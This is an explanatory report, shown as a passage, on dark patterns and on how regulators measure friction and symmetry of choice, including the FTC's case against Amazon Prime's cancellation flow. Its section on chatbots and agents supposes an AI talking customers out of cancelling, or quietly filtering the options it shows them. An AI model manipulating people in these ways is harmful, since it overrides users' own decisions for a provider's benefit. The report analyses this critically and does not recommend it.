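# Defining manipulation by AI agents through standards for friction and choice design

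## What are dark patterns, and what would it mean to define manipulation by a standard?

A dark pattern is a design that leads people into choices they would not otherwise make, to the provider's benefit. Subscriptions are the usual example. A person can join a video service with one click, but cancelling takes six: finding the account page, opening the billing menu, choosing "cancel", turning down a discount, picking a reason from a list and confirming. The service hasn't lied or removed the option to cancel, but customers who give up partway keep paying.

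Designers and researchers have used the term "dark patterns" since 2010, and regulators have begun to write rules about them that an inspector can check by counting. AI systems now do some of the selling, customer service and buying that used to happen on web pages, and they can influence people without showing them any buttons. Whether rules based on counting can work for these systems depends a good deal on what terms like "dark pattern" mean.

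Choice architecture is the broadest of those terms. It means the way a designer presents, orders, presets and words a set of options, which affects what people choose. The term comes from the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who wrote *Nudge*. Thaler (2018) recalled in *Nudge, not sludge* the book's simple idea that improving the environment in which people choose will lead them to choose more wisely, without removing any options. Enrolling workers in a pension plan by default is the classic nudge. Every service has a choice architecture, because some option has to come first and every box has to start out ticked or empty.

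Friction is the steps, time and effort that an interface demands before a person can do something. It can be useful, as when a bank asks for confirmation before a large transfer. Thaler and Sunstein call the harmful kind "sludge". UChicago News reports their example of a newspaper that sells subscriptions with one click but makes readers phone during limited hours to cancel. Thaler told Quartz that sludge consists of "friction and bad intentions", but elsewhere he and Sunstein describe it as excessive or unjustified friction, which leaves out intentions. A six-click cancellation process that resulted from years of neglect is sludge only under the second definition.

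### From a blog post to an ontology

Harry Brignull, a designer with a doctorate in cognitive science, introduced the idea of dark patterns in a blog post in July 2010. Brignull (2010), in *Dark Patterns*, described them as designs carefully crafted, with a knowledge of psychology, to trick people. He distinguished them from "antipatterns", which are ordinary bad designs that result from laziness or mistakes. His website later listed types of dark pattern under memorable names. The video service above is a "Roach Motel", which is easy to get into and hard to get out of. In *Part 3* of his later book on the subject, Brignull wrote that the list was more of a "rallying cry" than a rigorous classification.

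He and many researchers now prefer the term "deceptive design" because "dark" associates darkness with badness. *Theorizing Deception* (2024) describes the change. People still use the older term partly because some of these designs, such as the six screens, deceive nobody.

Gray, Kou and colleagues published the first academic overhaul of Brignull's types in 2018, in *The Dark (Patterns) Side of UX Design*. They gathered 118 examples from social media, designers' blogs, news sites and their own use of products. When they tried to sort these into Brignull's types, they found that some types named a strategy and others a setting, such as advertising or a shopping basket. So they regrouped everything under five strategies: nagging, obstruction, sneaking, interface interference and forced action.

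A year later, Mathur, Acar and colleagues (2019) measured how common dark patterns were on shopping websites in *Dark Patterns at Scale*. Their crawler visited about 11,000 sites, added products to carts and went as far as the checkout. They found 1,818 dark patterns of 15 types, on about 11 percent of the sites. They call this a lower bound because the method picked up only text and missed tricks of colour or layout. They recorded "Hard to Cancel" on 31 sites, but the crawler never bought anything, so it did not test cancellation.

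By then regulators were also publishing lists of dark patterns, often with new names for types that researchers had already described. In *An Ontology of Dark Patterns Knowledge*, Gray, Santos and colleagues (2024) took ten taxonomies, half of them from regulators and other public bodies, traced where each entry came from and merged the duplicates. An ontology here is an agreed vocabulary with a fixed structure. They reduced 262 entries to 64 or 65 types (the abstract and the body of the paper disagree by one) on three levels. High-level patterns are general strategies, meso-level patterns are particular approaches, and low-level patterns are the means of carrying them out on a screen.

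There are five high-level categories. The examples below come from the 2018 collection and the 2019 crawl.

| Category | What the design does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Obstruction | Makes a task harder than it needs to be, which puts people off doing it | Stamps.com made customers telephone during business hours to close an account |
| Sneaking | Hides, disguises or delays information that would make the user object | A florist's website added a $3.99 greeting card to an order after the buyer had asked for none |
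| Interface interference | Favours some actions over others, so that users get confused or miss an option | An installer showed its "custom" option in grey, as if disabled, though it worked |
| Forced action | Demands an extra or unrelated action before the user can go on | Windows 10 would not shut down or restart without installing a waiting update |
| Social engineering | Plays on cognitive biases and on the wish to follow social norms | Shopping sites used a random number generator to say how many people were "currently viewing" a product |

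Nagging was a separate strategy in 2018 but is now classed under forced action. Social engineering is a new strategy that includes the low-stock warnings, deadlines and claims about other shoppers that the 2019 crawl found in large numbers, though the researchers could show only a minority of them to be deceptive. The video service fits two meso-level patterns under obstruction, Roach Motel and Adding Steps. Adding Steps breaks the user's expectation that a task will take no more steps than the technology requires.

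### Turning a contested word into a measurement

People who share a vocabulary can still apply it differently. Operationalizing a concept means replacing a contested word, for inspection purposes, with something that two inspectors would measure the same way.

The 2019 crawl shows why dark patterns need a shared definition. Two of the researchers checked a sample of 200 clusters of website text for dark patterns, and their agreement was 0.74 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. That is respectable, but they were colleagues who had read the same literature and worked from the same examples. Differences between teams can be larger. Mathur and colleagues reported 9 "trick questions", confusing checkboxes that sign people up for marketing. They counted an opt-out box only if its wording was misleading, for instance because it opened by announcing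 the marketing emails. They left out 23 boxes that opened more plainly, but noted that the 2018 taxonomy would have included such boxes. The same websites therefore contain either 9 trick questions or 32, depending on the definition, and examining the websites further would not settle which count is right.

Testing countdown timers worked better. The crawler returned to the sites every four hours for five days, and the researchers called a timer deceptive if the same offer was still valid after it ran out, whether or not the timer reset. They found 157 of the 393 timers deceptive. The test requires no theory of manipulation, and a retailer who reran it on its own site should get the same answer as the researchers. But it is narrow, because a truthful timer also hurries people and still passes.

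For the video service, the obvious measurement is the number of steps it takes to join and to cancel. In *Vibe-Coding or Vibe-Shifting?* (2026), a proposal for how to audit software that generates web pages, Lin suggests similar measurements: compare the dimensions of the "Accept" and "Decline" buttons, flag text whose contrast falls below accessibility thresholds, and give the best score to a service that is as easy to cancel as to join. Small disputes remain, such as whether typing a password or waiting twenty seconds for a page to load counts as a step. Any legal test of symmetry of choice, the requirement that one option be no longer, harder or slower to take than its alternative, has to settle points like these.

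*What Makes a Dark Pattern… Dark?* (2021), by Arunesh Mathur, Mihir Kshirsagar and Jonathan Mayer, observes that regulations are usually much easier to turn into metrics than moral principles are. But compliance with a rule gives no reason to care about what the rule protects. That reason has to come from elsewhere, such as the money people lose, the time they waste or their right to decide for themselves. A step count is a proxy for one of these concerns, and it can fail to track it.

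### Intent, effect and design feature

The same 2021 paper compares 19 definitions of dark patterns from research, official reports and legislation, and finds no common core. Eight leave out the designer's role, nine describe no characteristic of the interface, and ten mention neither benefit nor harm. Several also don't fit their own examples. For example, Brignull defined dark patterns as tricks, but one of his types, "confirmshaming", openly uses guilt to steer people away from an option.

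For practical purposes the definitions fall into three kinds, according to what an inspector would have to find out.

Under an intent-based definition, influence is manipulation only if someone, or the system, aims at it. Brignull's original account defines dark patterns this way. The inspector of the video service has to find out why there are six screens. The design is a dark pattern if a manager added the discount offer and the list of reasons in order to reduce cancellations, but merely bad if the screens are left over from an old billing system that nobody has replaced. The definition matches the ordinary sense that manipulation is deliberate, and philosophers have refined the idea in several ways. But the evidence of intent is in the company's emails and meeting notes, which customers and outside researchers cannot see.

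An effect-based definition covers influence that impairs people's choices, whatever its aim, so the inspector has to find out what the six screens do to customers. The cleanest test would be to give some customers a one-click exit and see whether more of those trying to leave succeed. If the same share gets out either way, the screens are an annoyance, though on some accounts the wasted time is already a harm. It is hard to establish what customers would have chosen without the influence. The 2021 paper points out that preferences are unstable and differ from person to person, and that all marketing shapes them to some degree. A customer who accepts the discount on the fourth screen may have been worn down, or may have been glad of the offer.

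The remaining kind relies on observable features of the design. A rule of this kind is called an interface standard, and an inspector can check it by observing or testing the product, without knowing why anyone built it that way. If the standard says that leaving may take no more steps than joining, the video service fails because leaving takes six steps and joining takes one. The inspection takes a few minutes, and neither the company's motives nor the number of customers who managed to leave matters. This makes the standard easy to apply, but it can also give the wrong result. A service that adds a screen so that customers can save their files before it deletes them would also fail, while one that offers two equally large buttons, one of them labelled "No thanks, I like paying full price", would pass. A click count alone would miss the shaming in all 169 cases of confirmshaming that the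 2019 crawl found.

Actual definitions often combine these kinds of criteria. *Beyond Dark Patterns* (2023) proposes that a product contains a dark pattern when it lacks a function that the standard version has and the difference benefits the owner at the user's expense. The first condition can be checked by inspecting the product, given an agreed catalogue of standard versions, but the second depends on effects. The DETOUR Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in 2019, would have applied to interfaces with either the purpose or the substantial effect of impairing users' choices.

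Researchers have still moved away from defining dark patterns by intent. In 2018 Gray's team defined obstruction as making a task needlessly hard "with the intent to dissuade". The 2024 ontology drops those words, and its opening description of dark patterns applies "regardless of the designer's intent". When the team showed its draft definitions to a network of researchers, regulators and campaigners, the replies supported focusing on how the patterns work rather than on motive.

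AI is another reason for the drift, because someone with no design training can now ask a model for a subscription page and publish whatever comes back. Lin points out that such models were trained on a web full of dark patterns and may reproduce them as if they were normal design. In that case, customers may well get stuck in the six-click exit even though nobody decided to trap them.

### Chatbots and agents

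A chatbot, or conversational AI system, talks with users in ordinary language. Examples include general assistants, companion apps and customer-service assistants. An agent takes actions for a user, such as comparing, buying or cancelling. One product can do both, so the useful distinction is who takes the last step. When people use a chatbot, they still decide and act themselves, and the chatbot influences them mostly through what it writes. An agent makes some of the decisions for the user, who may see only the result.

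Suppose the video service replaces its six screens with a chat window, and the customer types "please cancel my subscription". The chatbot may do it immediately, or it may ask what went wrong, mention a series that starts next week, or write that it will be sad to see the customer go. It can adapt its wording to each customer and to what they have just said. The customer has nothing to click, so the click count is zero whether the chatbot cancels immediately or tries to talk them out of it.

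Now suppose the customer tells an AI agent to cancel. The agent may get through six screens in a few seconds, so the friction would hardly matter. But if the customer asks it to find a cheaper service, the agent decides which services to look at, which to put first and which to leave out. Those decisions are also choice architecture, and an inspector who examined only the sellers' websites would not see them.

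Gray and colleagues meant the high-level categories in their ontology to apply to any technology, including voice interfaces, and most of them do apply to chatbots. A chatbot can obstruct a cancellation or sneak in a charge, and social engineering may suit it better than it ever suited a web page. But the team expects only the low-level patterns to be readily detectable, because those refer to particular things on a screen, such as a pre-ticked box or a greyed-out button. The higher levels need interpretation, which makes them hard or impossible to detect at scale. A conversation can involve all of the strategies while having almost none of the screen elements. An interface standard for chatbots or agents would therefore need its own low-level patterns, written in terms of messages and actions, that two inspectors could agree on as easily as they can on a countdown timer.

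## How do existing rules measure friction and equal choice?

Some rules compare the number of steps needed to accept something with the number needed to refuse it, and others require that leaving a service be as easy as joining it. Germany and the EU have gone further and specified buttons that companies must provide. The EU has also banned online platforms from manipulating people through their interfaces, but without defining exactly what counts as manipulation. Inspectors can check step counts and buttons directly, but under the general ban they have to argue that an interface is manipulative.

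### Comparing two paths

The regulations that implement the California Consumer Privacy Act count the steps a choice takes. The Act lets people tell a business not to sell or share their personal information, and section 7004 of the regulations governs how businesses take such requests and obtain consent. Under the text that the California Privacy Protection Agency, or CPPA (2026), has applied since 1 January 2026, the path to a more privacy-protective option must not be "longer or more difficult or time-consuming" than the path to a less protective one. The regulation's term for this is "symmetry in choice", though a business may make refusing easier than accepting.

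Most of the precision is in the examples. All of these designs fail:

- Opting out of the sale of personal information takes more steps than opting in.
- A banner offers "Accept All" and "Preferences", so accepting takes one step and refusing takes more. ("Accept All" and "Decline All" would be fine.)
- A prompt offers "Yes" and "Ask me later", with no way to decline for good.
- The "yes" button is larger than the "no" button, or has a more eye-catching colour.

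For opting out, the count starts when the consumer clicks the "Do Not Sell or Share My Personal Information" link and ends when the request is complete. It therefore excludes the effort of finding the link, which other provisions cover. The link must be about as large and visible as the links around it, and a business can't make people search a privacy policy for the way to opt out.

The regulation is less definite about other kinds of friction. A business must not add "unnecessary burden or friction", but if it makes people wait for no reason or fill in duplicate forms, it only "may be" in violation. The same applies if it knowingly leaves a link broken. In comments to the agency in April, the consumer organization Consumer Reports (2026) asked for leaving a known broken link unrepaired to be a definite violation after a reasonable time for repairs.

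The agency had already tightened the text for 2026, and the state approved the changes in September 2025, according to the Office of Administrative Law's *Notice of Approval of Regulatory Action* (2025). Prighter's *Requirements for Methods for Submitting CCPA Requests and Obtaining Consumer Consent* contains what appears to be the earlier version, which has no example about button size or colour. That version also counted the steps for opting in from the consumer's "first indication" of interest, and a business and an inspector could easily disagree about when that occurred. The current example refers instead to a link for learning more about opting in, though it doesn't explicitly state that the count begins there. Another new example concerns people who close a consent window without choosing. Greenberg Traurig's lawyers conclude in *Revised and New CCPA Regulations Set to Take Effect*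 that the agency will not accept closing a cookie banner as consent.

Section 7004 also defines dark patterns by their effect. An interface is a dark pattern if it "has the effect of substantially subverting or impairing user autonomy", decision-making or choice. The company's intent is "not determinative", but remains "a factor to be considered". If a business meant no harm but knows that its interface impairs choice and does nothing about it, the interface is still a dark pattern. For example, if the video service's six screens stood in front of a privacy opt-out instead of a cancellation, a manager who had read the complaints could not defend the screens as leftovers from an old billing system. An inspector may still need evidence of what the company knew, but complaints are easier to find than evidence of motive.

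The definition of consent excludes agreement that a business obtains through a dark pattern. If a company sells people's data after they agree through a banner that favors accepting over refusing, it is treated as if it had never asked them.

France's data protection regulator, the CNIL, applies a similar comparison to cookies, the small files that websites store on a visitor's device, often to track them for advertising. Its 2020 guidelines require that refusing cookies be as easy as accepting them. A non-binding recommendation published with the guidelines suggests putting the option to refuse on the same screen as the option to accept, and making the buttons equally large and noticeable. A clear "Continue without accepting" link can also be enough. The CNIL has since fined Google and Facebook over banners that took one click to accept and several to refuse. The EU's General Data Protection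 Regulation (GDPR) separately requires that withdrawing consent be as easy as giving it.

### "At least as easy" cancellation

Joining and leaving a subscription are harder to compare than saying yes and saying no, because they are different tasks. A new customer may have to enter an address and a card number, and a departing one may have to prove their identity. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) adopted its *Negative Option Rule*, better known as the click-to-cancel rule, in October 2024. The rule covered any arrangement in which a seller treats a customer's silence as agreement to keep paying. Sellers had to provide a simple way to cancel that was "at least as easy to use" as the way to sign up.

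Without the word "simple", a company with a ten-screen sign-up could have defended a ten-screen exit. The FTC explained that the comparison covered time, burden, expense and ease of use, not just the number of clicks, and that the two mechanisms did not have to be identical. The more concrete requirements were that customers could cancel through the medium they had used to join and could easily find the cancellation control when they wanted to leave. A seller could have used an answering machine if it acted on the messages promptly, but not a telephone line open only from midnight to 3 a.m., even if those were its normal hours.

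The rule also barred sellers from making customers deal with a "live or virtual representative (such as a chatbot)" to cancel unless the customers had done so to join. The US Chamber of Commerce had asked the FTC to confirm that web chat was acceptable for anyone who had signed up online. The FTC refused, saying that sellers often obstructed cancellation by requiring a conversation to cancel but not to join. The rule would have let most customers cancel without using a chatbot. For those who had joined through one, however, it set no standard for the conversation beyond the general requirement of simplicity.

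Businesses never had to comply with the cancellation provisions, because a federal appeals court vacated the whole rule on 8 July 2025, six days before the deadline. The Eighth Circuit decided the case, *Custom Communications, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission*, on procedural grounds. If an amended rule will affect the economy by $100 million a year or more, the FTC must publish a preliminary analysis of its costs, benefits and alternatives for public comment. The FTC had estimated a smaller effect. An administrative law judge then found that costs would pass $100 million unless each of the roughly 106,000 affected businesses needed fewer than 23 hours of professional help at the lowest rates. The FTC accepted the finding but published only a final analysis, along with the finished rule. The court held that the challengers had lost a real chance to argue for a less burdensome alternative.

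The challengers also argued that "easy" cancellation was too vague, because the law requires FTC rules to define unfair practices "with specificity". The Eighth Circuit did not decide this point, so its ruling does not establish whether "at least as easy" is precise enough to enforce.

The FTC restarted its rulemaking in March 2026 with *Rule Concerning the Use of Prenotification Negative Option Plans* (2026), an advance notice that seeks comments before the agency proposes any text. Comments were due by 13 April, according to the SBA Office of Advocacy's *FTC Seeks Public Feedback on Negative Option Plans* (2026). Meanwhile, the court's decision has revived the original 1973 rule, which covers only arrangements like book-of-the-month clubs. The FTC estimated that about 25 sellers were subject to it in 2024. A 2010 statute, the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act, still requires online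 sellers to offer "simple mechanisms" for stopping recurring charges, but does not require them to be as simple as sign-up.

Several of the FTC's new questions are about measurement. The agency wants to know how long people take to join and to cancel, counted from when they reach the website or dial the number and including time spent waiting for a representative. It asked for the average times and the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles. The percentiles are useful because an average can hide a group of customers who get badly stuck. Complaints about these subscriptions had risen from at least 33 a day in late 2020 to more than 90 a day in 2025.

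New York City adopted its own click-to-cancel rule without waiting for the FTC. Campbell (2026), in *Mamdani announces new Click-to-Cancel rule for New York City*, described it as a revival of the federal rule. Hanford-Ostmann and Barrett (2026), in *NYC's click-to-cancel rule takes effect Oct. 1*, reported that subscriptions must be as easy to cancel as to start from 1 October 2026.

California's automatic-renewal law, as amended from July 2025, sets rules for cancellation that an inspector can check without measuring the sign-up process. A business that lets customers sign up online must let them cancel online, without steps that obstruct or delay them. It can provide a prominent link or button in the customer's account or device settings, or a ready-made cancellation email for the customer to send. It can require account holders to log in first.

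The biggest difference concerns retention attempts, meaning any message or screen that tries to reverse a customer's stated decision to leave. In 2023 the FTC proposed to ban these "saves" unless the customer first agreed to hear them. One customer had described spending nearly half an hour on the phone insisting on cancelling a radio subscription before the company hung up. Companies replied that people might not know they would lose data or access to emergency services, and that some would welcome a lower price. Asking permission to make an offer would also add a step. The FTC dropped the ban from the final rule but warned that offers that put customers through burdensome steps would still violate the requirement that cancelling be simple.

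California allows a business to make an offer to a customer who is cancelling, but the customer must be able to skip it. On a website, the business may show a discount or explain the consequences of leaving, as long as a "click to cancel" button stays prominently in view next to the offer. On the telephone, the representative must first explain that the customer can finish cancelling at any time by saying so, and must process the cancellation promptly once the customer does. These rules don't limit how tempting the offer can be, so an inspector can check compliance without judging whether the offer was manipulative.

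### Prescribed buttons

Germany avoids the comparison by specifying how cancellation must work. Since July 2022, section 312k of its Civil Code has required a cancellation button on websites where consumers can sign up for ongoing paid contracts, such as gym memberships and streaming subscriptions. The button must be labelled with the German for "cancel contracts here" or something equally clear. It must lead directly to a page where customers identify themselves and the contract, state when they want it to end, and press a second button labelled "cancel now". Both buttons and the page must be permanently available and easy to reach. The company must immediately confirm the cancellation in writing. If it doesn't provide the buttons properly, customers can end the contract at any time without a notice period, even if no regulator has noticed the violation.

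The EU has adopted much of this design for a different right. Consumers who buy online can generally withdraw from the contract within 14 days without giving a reason. Since 19 June 2026, an amendment to the Consumer Rights Directive has required traders to offer an online withdrawal function. It must be labelled "withdraw from contract here" or an unambiguous equivalent, and stay available and prominent throughout the withdrawal period. The customer gives a name, the details of the contract and an address for the receipt, then presses "confirm withdrawal". The trader must send a receipt showing the date and time.

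This is a cooling-off right, so someone who has paid for a streaming service for three years can't use it to cancel. In countries without a rule like Germany's, that customer may see a prominent option to undo last week's purchase but still have to search for how to cancel an old subscription.

### Open-ended bans

Article 25 of the EU's Digital Services Act, which has applied generally since February 2024, forbids online platforms from designing or running their interfaces in a way that "deceives or manipulates" users, or that otherwise "materially distorts or impairs" their ability to make free and informed decisions. It does not prescribe a particular path or button. The recitals, which explain the law's purpose, include practices that do this "either on purpose or in effect". A regulator therefore has to show that the distortion is material, but not that it was intended.

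The article lists three practices on which the European Commission may issue guidelines: making some choices more prominent, repeatedly asking people for a choice they have already made, and making it harder to leave a service than to join. These resemble the Californian examples, but listing them as subjects for guidance does not by itself ban them in all circumstances, as a legal blacklist would.

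The ban in Article 25 has large gaps. It applies only to online platforms such as social networks, marketplaces and app stores, which store content for their users and make it public. It generally exempts small companies. A shop that sells only its own goods is not a platform, and neither is the video service if it shows only its own catalogue. The chatbot that handles the service's cancellations would normally fall outside the ban too.

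Paragraph 2 also excludes practices "covered by" the GDPR or by the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, the EU's general law on how traders treat consumers. If "covered" means everything within the scope of those laws, there may be little left for Article 25, because most of what a platform does to its users involves either their data or a commercial decision. A narrower reading would exclude only practices that those laws already prohibit. The Commission has been preparing a Digital Fairness Act that could close some of these gaps.

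### One banner under each kind of rule

Suppose a website shows a banner about advertising cookies. The visitor can accept them in one step by clicking "Accept all". Refusing takes three steps, because the visitor has to click "Preferences", turn off a switch marked "Advertising" and click "Save".

| Kind of rule | What the inspector checks | One step to accept, three to refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison of two paths | Steps, difficulty and time on each path | Fails in California and France |
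| "At least as easy" exit | Time, burden, expense and ease of leaving, against joining | Probably fails, if the same steps applied to a subscription |
| Prescribed button | Whether the required control exists, with the right label and place | Can pass, if the three steps are the prescribed ones |
| Open-ended ban | Whether the design deceives, manipulates or materially impairs choice | Arguable, but Article 25 probably does not apply to cookie consent |

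The Californian inspector hardly has to count the steps, because the banner matches one of the examples in section 7004. It would still fail if the switch were already off, because refusing would take two steps, which is one too many, and visitors couldn't see the switch's position until they opened the menu. Replacing "Preferences" with "Decline all" would fix the asymmetry, but the business would still need another way for people to opt out of the sale of their data. In the version of the rules found in Prighter's *Requests to Opt-out of Sale/Sharing*, a cookie banner is not by itself an acceptable method. The French inspector would reject the original banner for the same reason as the Californian inspector.

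The cancellation rules do not apply to cookies, but a subscription could have the same imbalance, taking one click to start and three to stop. Under the 2024 federal rule, that would have been strong but not conclusive evidence of a violation. The company could have argued that three quick clicks were no more burdensome than a single click at the end of a long form. Under California's renewal law, the outcome would depend on what the extra steps were. A login would be acceptable, but a compulsory page of special offers with no cancel button in view would not.

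The German rule can produce the opposite result. Its prescribed procedure has about three steps: press the first button, fill in the page and press the second. A service with one-click sign-up that follows this procedure complies, even though leaving takes longer than joining. A service that lets people cancel with one click on a button marked "Manage membership" probably fails, because the label does not tell them that they can cancel there. Counting steps would rank the second service above the first.

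Consent to advertising cookies falls under the GDPR and the EU's separate privacy rules for electronic communications. If the banner appeared on a large social network, someone might reasonably argue that it impairs free choice under Article 25, but the exclusion in paragraph 2 would probably leave the complaint to those laws, under which data protection regulators already compare the two paths.

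### What a step count leaves out

Now suppose the website replaces its banner with one that has two buttons, "Accept all" and "Decline all", so that either choice takes one step. The company can still do a lot to discourage people from refusing.

A consent banner can make "Accept all" bright green and "Decline all" pale grey. Section 7004 and the French recommendation both address this, but neither can be applied by counting alone. Lin's measurements of size and contrast would partly show whether the two buttons are equally prominent, but which colour is more eye-catching depends partly on the rest of the page.

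A designer could also use confirmshaming, such as changing "Decline all" to "No, I don't mind seeing worse articles". California's privacy agency wrote in its 2022 statement of reasons that consumers' choices should not be "manipulated, subverted, or impaired" by dark patterns (CPPA, 2022). Its draft regulations that year prohibited wording that guilts or shames people, but the agency removed the prohibition before adopting them. The current text bans misleading statements and omissions, but a label can shame people without misleading them. An inspector would then have to rely on the general ban on choice architecture that interferes with a choice. The German and EU button rules deal with wording more reliably because the law specifies the words.

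The website could also show a spinning wheel for twenty seconds after someone declines. This adds no steps, but timing the process would reveal the delay, and section 7004 covers paths that are more "time-consuming" as well as longer ones. The remaining dispute would be whether the site needed the time. An outside observer can't tell a slow server from a deliberate pause, which is one reason for the FTC to collect typical times across an industry.

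Repeated prompts are harder to notice because an inspector usually tests one visit. Someone who accepts clicks once and never sees the banner again. If the site asks everyone else again each week, a person who always declines will click 52 times in a year, even though each banner is symmetrical. Rules can address this by counting over a period instead of a single visit, and some do. California's privacy statute makes a business wait at least 12 months before asking someone who has opted out to allow the sale of their data again. The CNIL treats remembering a refusal for six months as good practice. These limits are as easy to check as a step count if the inspector visits more than once.

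Some of what a step count misses can be measured in other ways, but this makes the rule longer, and a company can still find a tactic the rule doesn't cover. The German law offers the most certainty because a company can check its buttons in a few minutes, but it doesn't apply to cookie banners or to a chatbot that talks people into a more expensive plan. Article 25 could cover new kinds of manipulative design on platforms, but a platform with an unusual design may not know whether it complies until a regulator or court decides.

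California's privacy regulations use examples to settle the common cases and an effect-based definition to cover the rest. A business can learn from the examples that its banner will fail, but not that it will pass, because a banner that avoids every example can still be a dark pattern if it substantially impairs people's choices.

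## What did regulators have to prove in the main enforcement cases?

California's privacy agency accused Honda of denying customers an equal choice because refusing cookies took two clicks and allowing them took one. The French regulator relied on a similar comparison when it fined Google and Facebook. The FTC's case against Amazon was harder to prove because the law requires cancellation to be "simple" but doesn't define the word. The number of steps hardly mattered in the FTC's case against Epic Games. Evidence of what the companies knew came up several times, but it mostly affected how much they might pay and whether their executives were liable too.

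### Six clicks to leave Amazon Prime

The FTC sued Amazon in June 2023 over Prime, its subscription for fast delivery and streaming, and added three executives as defendants that September. The agency relied mainly on the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act, or ROSCA, the 2010 statute that governs online subscriptions. Under ROSCA, a seller must clearly disclose the terms before obtaining a customer's billing information, get the customer's express informed consent before charging them, and provide simple mechanisms for stopping the charges. The FTC accused Amazon of violating all three requirements.

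Joining Prime took one or two clicks. According to the FTC's *Amended Complaint for Permanent Injunction* (2023), shoppers heading to checkout saw a page with a prominent orange button, marked "Get FREE Two-Day Shipping" in one version, and a much less noticeable link for declining. Clicking the button enrolled them in Prime, even if they then abandoned the purchase.

The FTC described leaving as a "four-page, six-click, fifteen-option" process. Amazon's internal name for it was "Iliad", which the FTC found fitting for something so long and arduous. From 2016 until spring 2023, a customer cancelling on a computer had to:

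1. Open the account menu on Amazon's website and choose "Prime Membership", the eleventh link in the third column.
2. Click "Manage Membership", which opened another menu.
3. Click "End Membership", which did not end the membership but led to the first Iliad page.
4. Get past a summary of the Prime services they had used and click "Continue to Cancel", not "Remind Me Later" or "Keep My Benefits".
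5. Turn down offers such as annual payment or a student discount, and click "Continue to Cancel" again.
6. Click "End Now", the last of five options on the final page.

Many of the other buttons and links took the customer out of the process without cancelling anything. On a phone, cancelling took at least eight clicks on eight pages.

These numbers depend on what one counts. The FTC's four pages include the account page that led to Iliad, while the judge later described Iliad as three pages. The FTC also treated "End Now" as the only one of the five final options that cancelled immediately. But the option before it, "End on [date]", turned off automatic renewal, and ROSCA is about stopping recurring charges, so Amazon could reasonably have called that a way to cancel too. Cancelling would still be harder than joining with either adjustment.

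The FTC objected to the design of Iliad, Amazon's cancellation process, and did not argue that six clicks exceeded a legal limit. After Amazon shortened Iliad in 2023, cancelling on a computer still took five clicks. The FTC objected to the new version partly because it was hard to find and still showed customers material meant to discourage them from cancelling. It also described features of the original that the number of clicks doesn't reflect, including warning icons near the cancel option and animation and colour used to draw attention to the buttons for staying.

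### What Amazon's documents showed

The FTC alleged that Amazon's designers and researchers had warned for years that people were joining Prime by accident. It also alleged that the company tested clearer sign-up pages four times between 2018 and 2021, and that each time subscriptions fell and executives had the changes undone. Many of the figures are blacked out in the public version of the complaint.

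At a meeting in June 2019, Neil Lindsay, one of the executives the FTC sued, suggested making it as easy to decline Prime as to join, an idea he called "scary". Amazon had evidently considered this principle, symmetry of choice, without prompting from a regulator. Russell Grandinetti, another defendant, told staff to improve the sign-up process only "while not hurting signups". In September 2020 the company added a proper "No thanks" button and moved the price out of the small print, but it reversed the changes after they threatened Prime's financial targets.

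Staff raised problems with cancellation too. A working group reported in 2020 that customers had trouble finding Iliad and sometimes left it early because they thought they had finished cancelling. A 2021 memorandum included the question "How easy should we make it to cancel Prime?" and mentioned the possibility of one-click cancellation. According to the FTC, Lindsay and a third executive, Jamil Ghani, made no changes in response. Amazon measured Iliad's success by the number of cancellations it prevented.

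Vice's *FTC Sues Amazon Over Tricking Users Into Signing Up for Prime* cited an earlier report, based on leaked documents, that cancellations dropped by 14 percent after Amazon introduced Iliad. That figure doesn't show how many customers got stuck, because some may have stayed because they liked one of the offers. The FTC later gave the court better evidence. Many customers who entered Iliad without cancelling used no Prime benefits in the next 90 days, and some customers left Iliad without clicking a button to keep their membership. If people had changed their minds because Prime was worth having, more of them would probably have used it.

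### What the judge decided before trial

The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington denied Amazon's request to dismiss the case in its *Order Denying Defendants' Motions to Dismiss* (2024). According to Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz's *Court Allows FTC's Lawsuit Over Amazon Prime's Sign-Up and Cancellation Procedure*, the court noted that requiring six clicks and four screens complicated cancellation. At that stage, the court only had to decide whether the FTC's claim could go forward.

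The more important ruling came on 17 September 2025, days before the trial. Both sides had asked Judge John Chun of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington for summary judgment, which lets a judge decide an issue when no reasonable jury could find for the other side. In his *Order* (2025), Chun found that Amazon had clearly violated ROSCA in one way, by obtaining customers' billing information before it disclosed all of Prime's terms.

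Judge Chun could see from screenshots that Amazon collected payment details on a page that came before the page with the terms. Amazon argued that it disclosed the terms before getting consent to use those details for Prime, but Chun pointed out that ROSCA requires disclosure before a seller obtains them. The FTC did not have to show that anyone had misunderstood the pages or that Amazon had meant to mislead them. The only ROSCA violation that the court found without a jury depended on the order of two pages, which an inspector could check as easily as the number of clicks.

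Chun left the other two requirements to a jury. On disclosure and consent, the FTC had survey evidence and a checkout page where Amazon called Prime "FREE" four times. Amazon's experts maintained that shoppers would notice the terms and understand that clicking the coloured button bought Prime.

On cancellation, the FTC argued that "simple" meant "easy", and Amazon argued that it meant "readily understood or performed". Chun adopted Amazon's definition because it was the plain meaning of the word when Congress passed ROSCA. Under this definition, the number of clicks is relevant but not decisive, since six obvious clicks might be readily performed and a two-click process might fail because the first button has a misleading label.

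The FTC's evidence against Iliad included an "End Membership" button that didn't end the membership and three further pages on which customers had to confirm they wanted to leave. Amazon had studies suggesting that people could find, understand and complete the process, and that other digital subscriptions worked similarly. It also argued that customers could cancel by phone, email, online chat or a help page. The FTC replied that few customers used these methods, and Chun held that a jury could find them not simple if a reasonable customer wouldn't have known about them.

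Amazon's lawyers also argued that ROSCA was too vague to enforce, partly because no court had explained what "simple mechanisms" were. Chun rejected this defence because a civil law about economic activity is unconstitutionally vague only if it amounts to "no rule or standard at all", and ROSCA uses familiar terms. Under his ruling, the agency could enforce a cancellation requirement that set no numerical standard. The ruling doesn't settle whether the click-to-cancel rule was specific enough, which the Eighth Circuit left open.

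The company's free-speech defence also failed. Chun found that ROSCA regulates how companies sell things online and at most burdens their speech incidentally. A law limiting what a chatbot may write to a departing customer could face a stronger free-speech objection, because it would restrict the wording directly.

### Where knowledge mattered

A company can violate ROSCA without knowing that its interface is confusing. Regulators had to prove knowledge separately to hold the executives personally liable and to make Amazon pay civil penalties.

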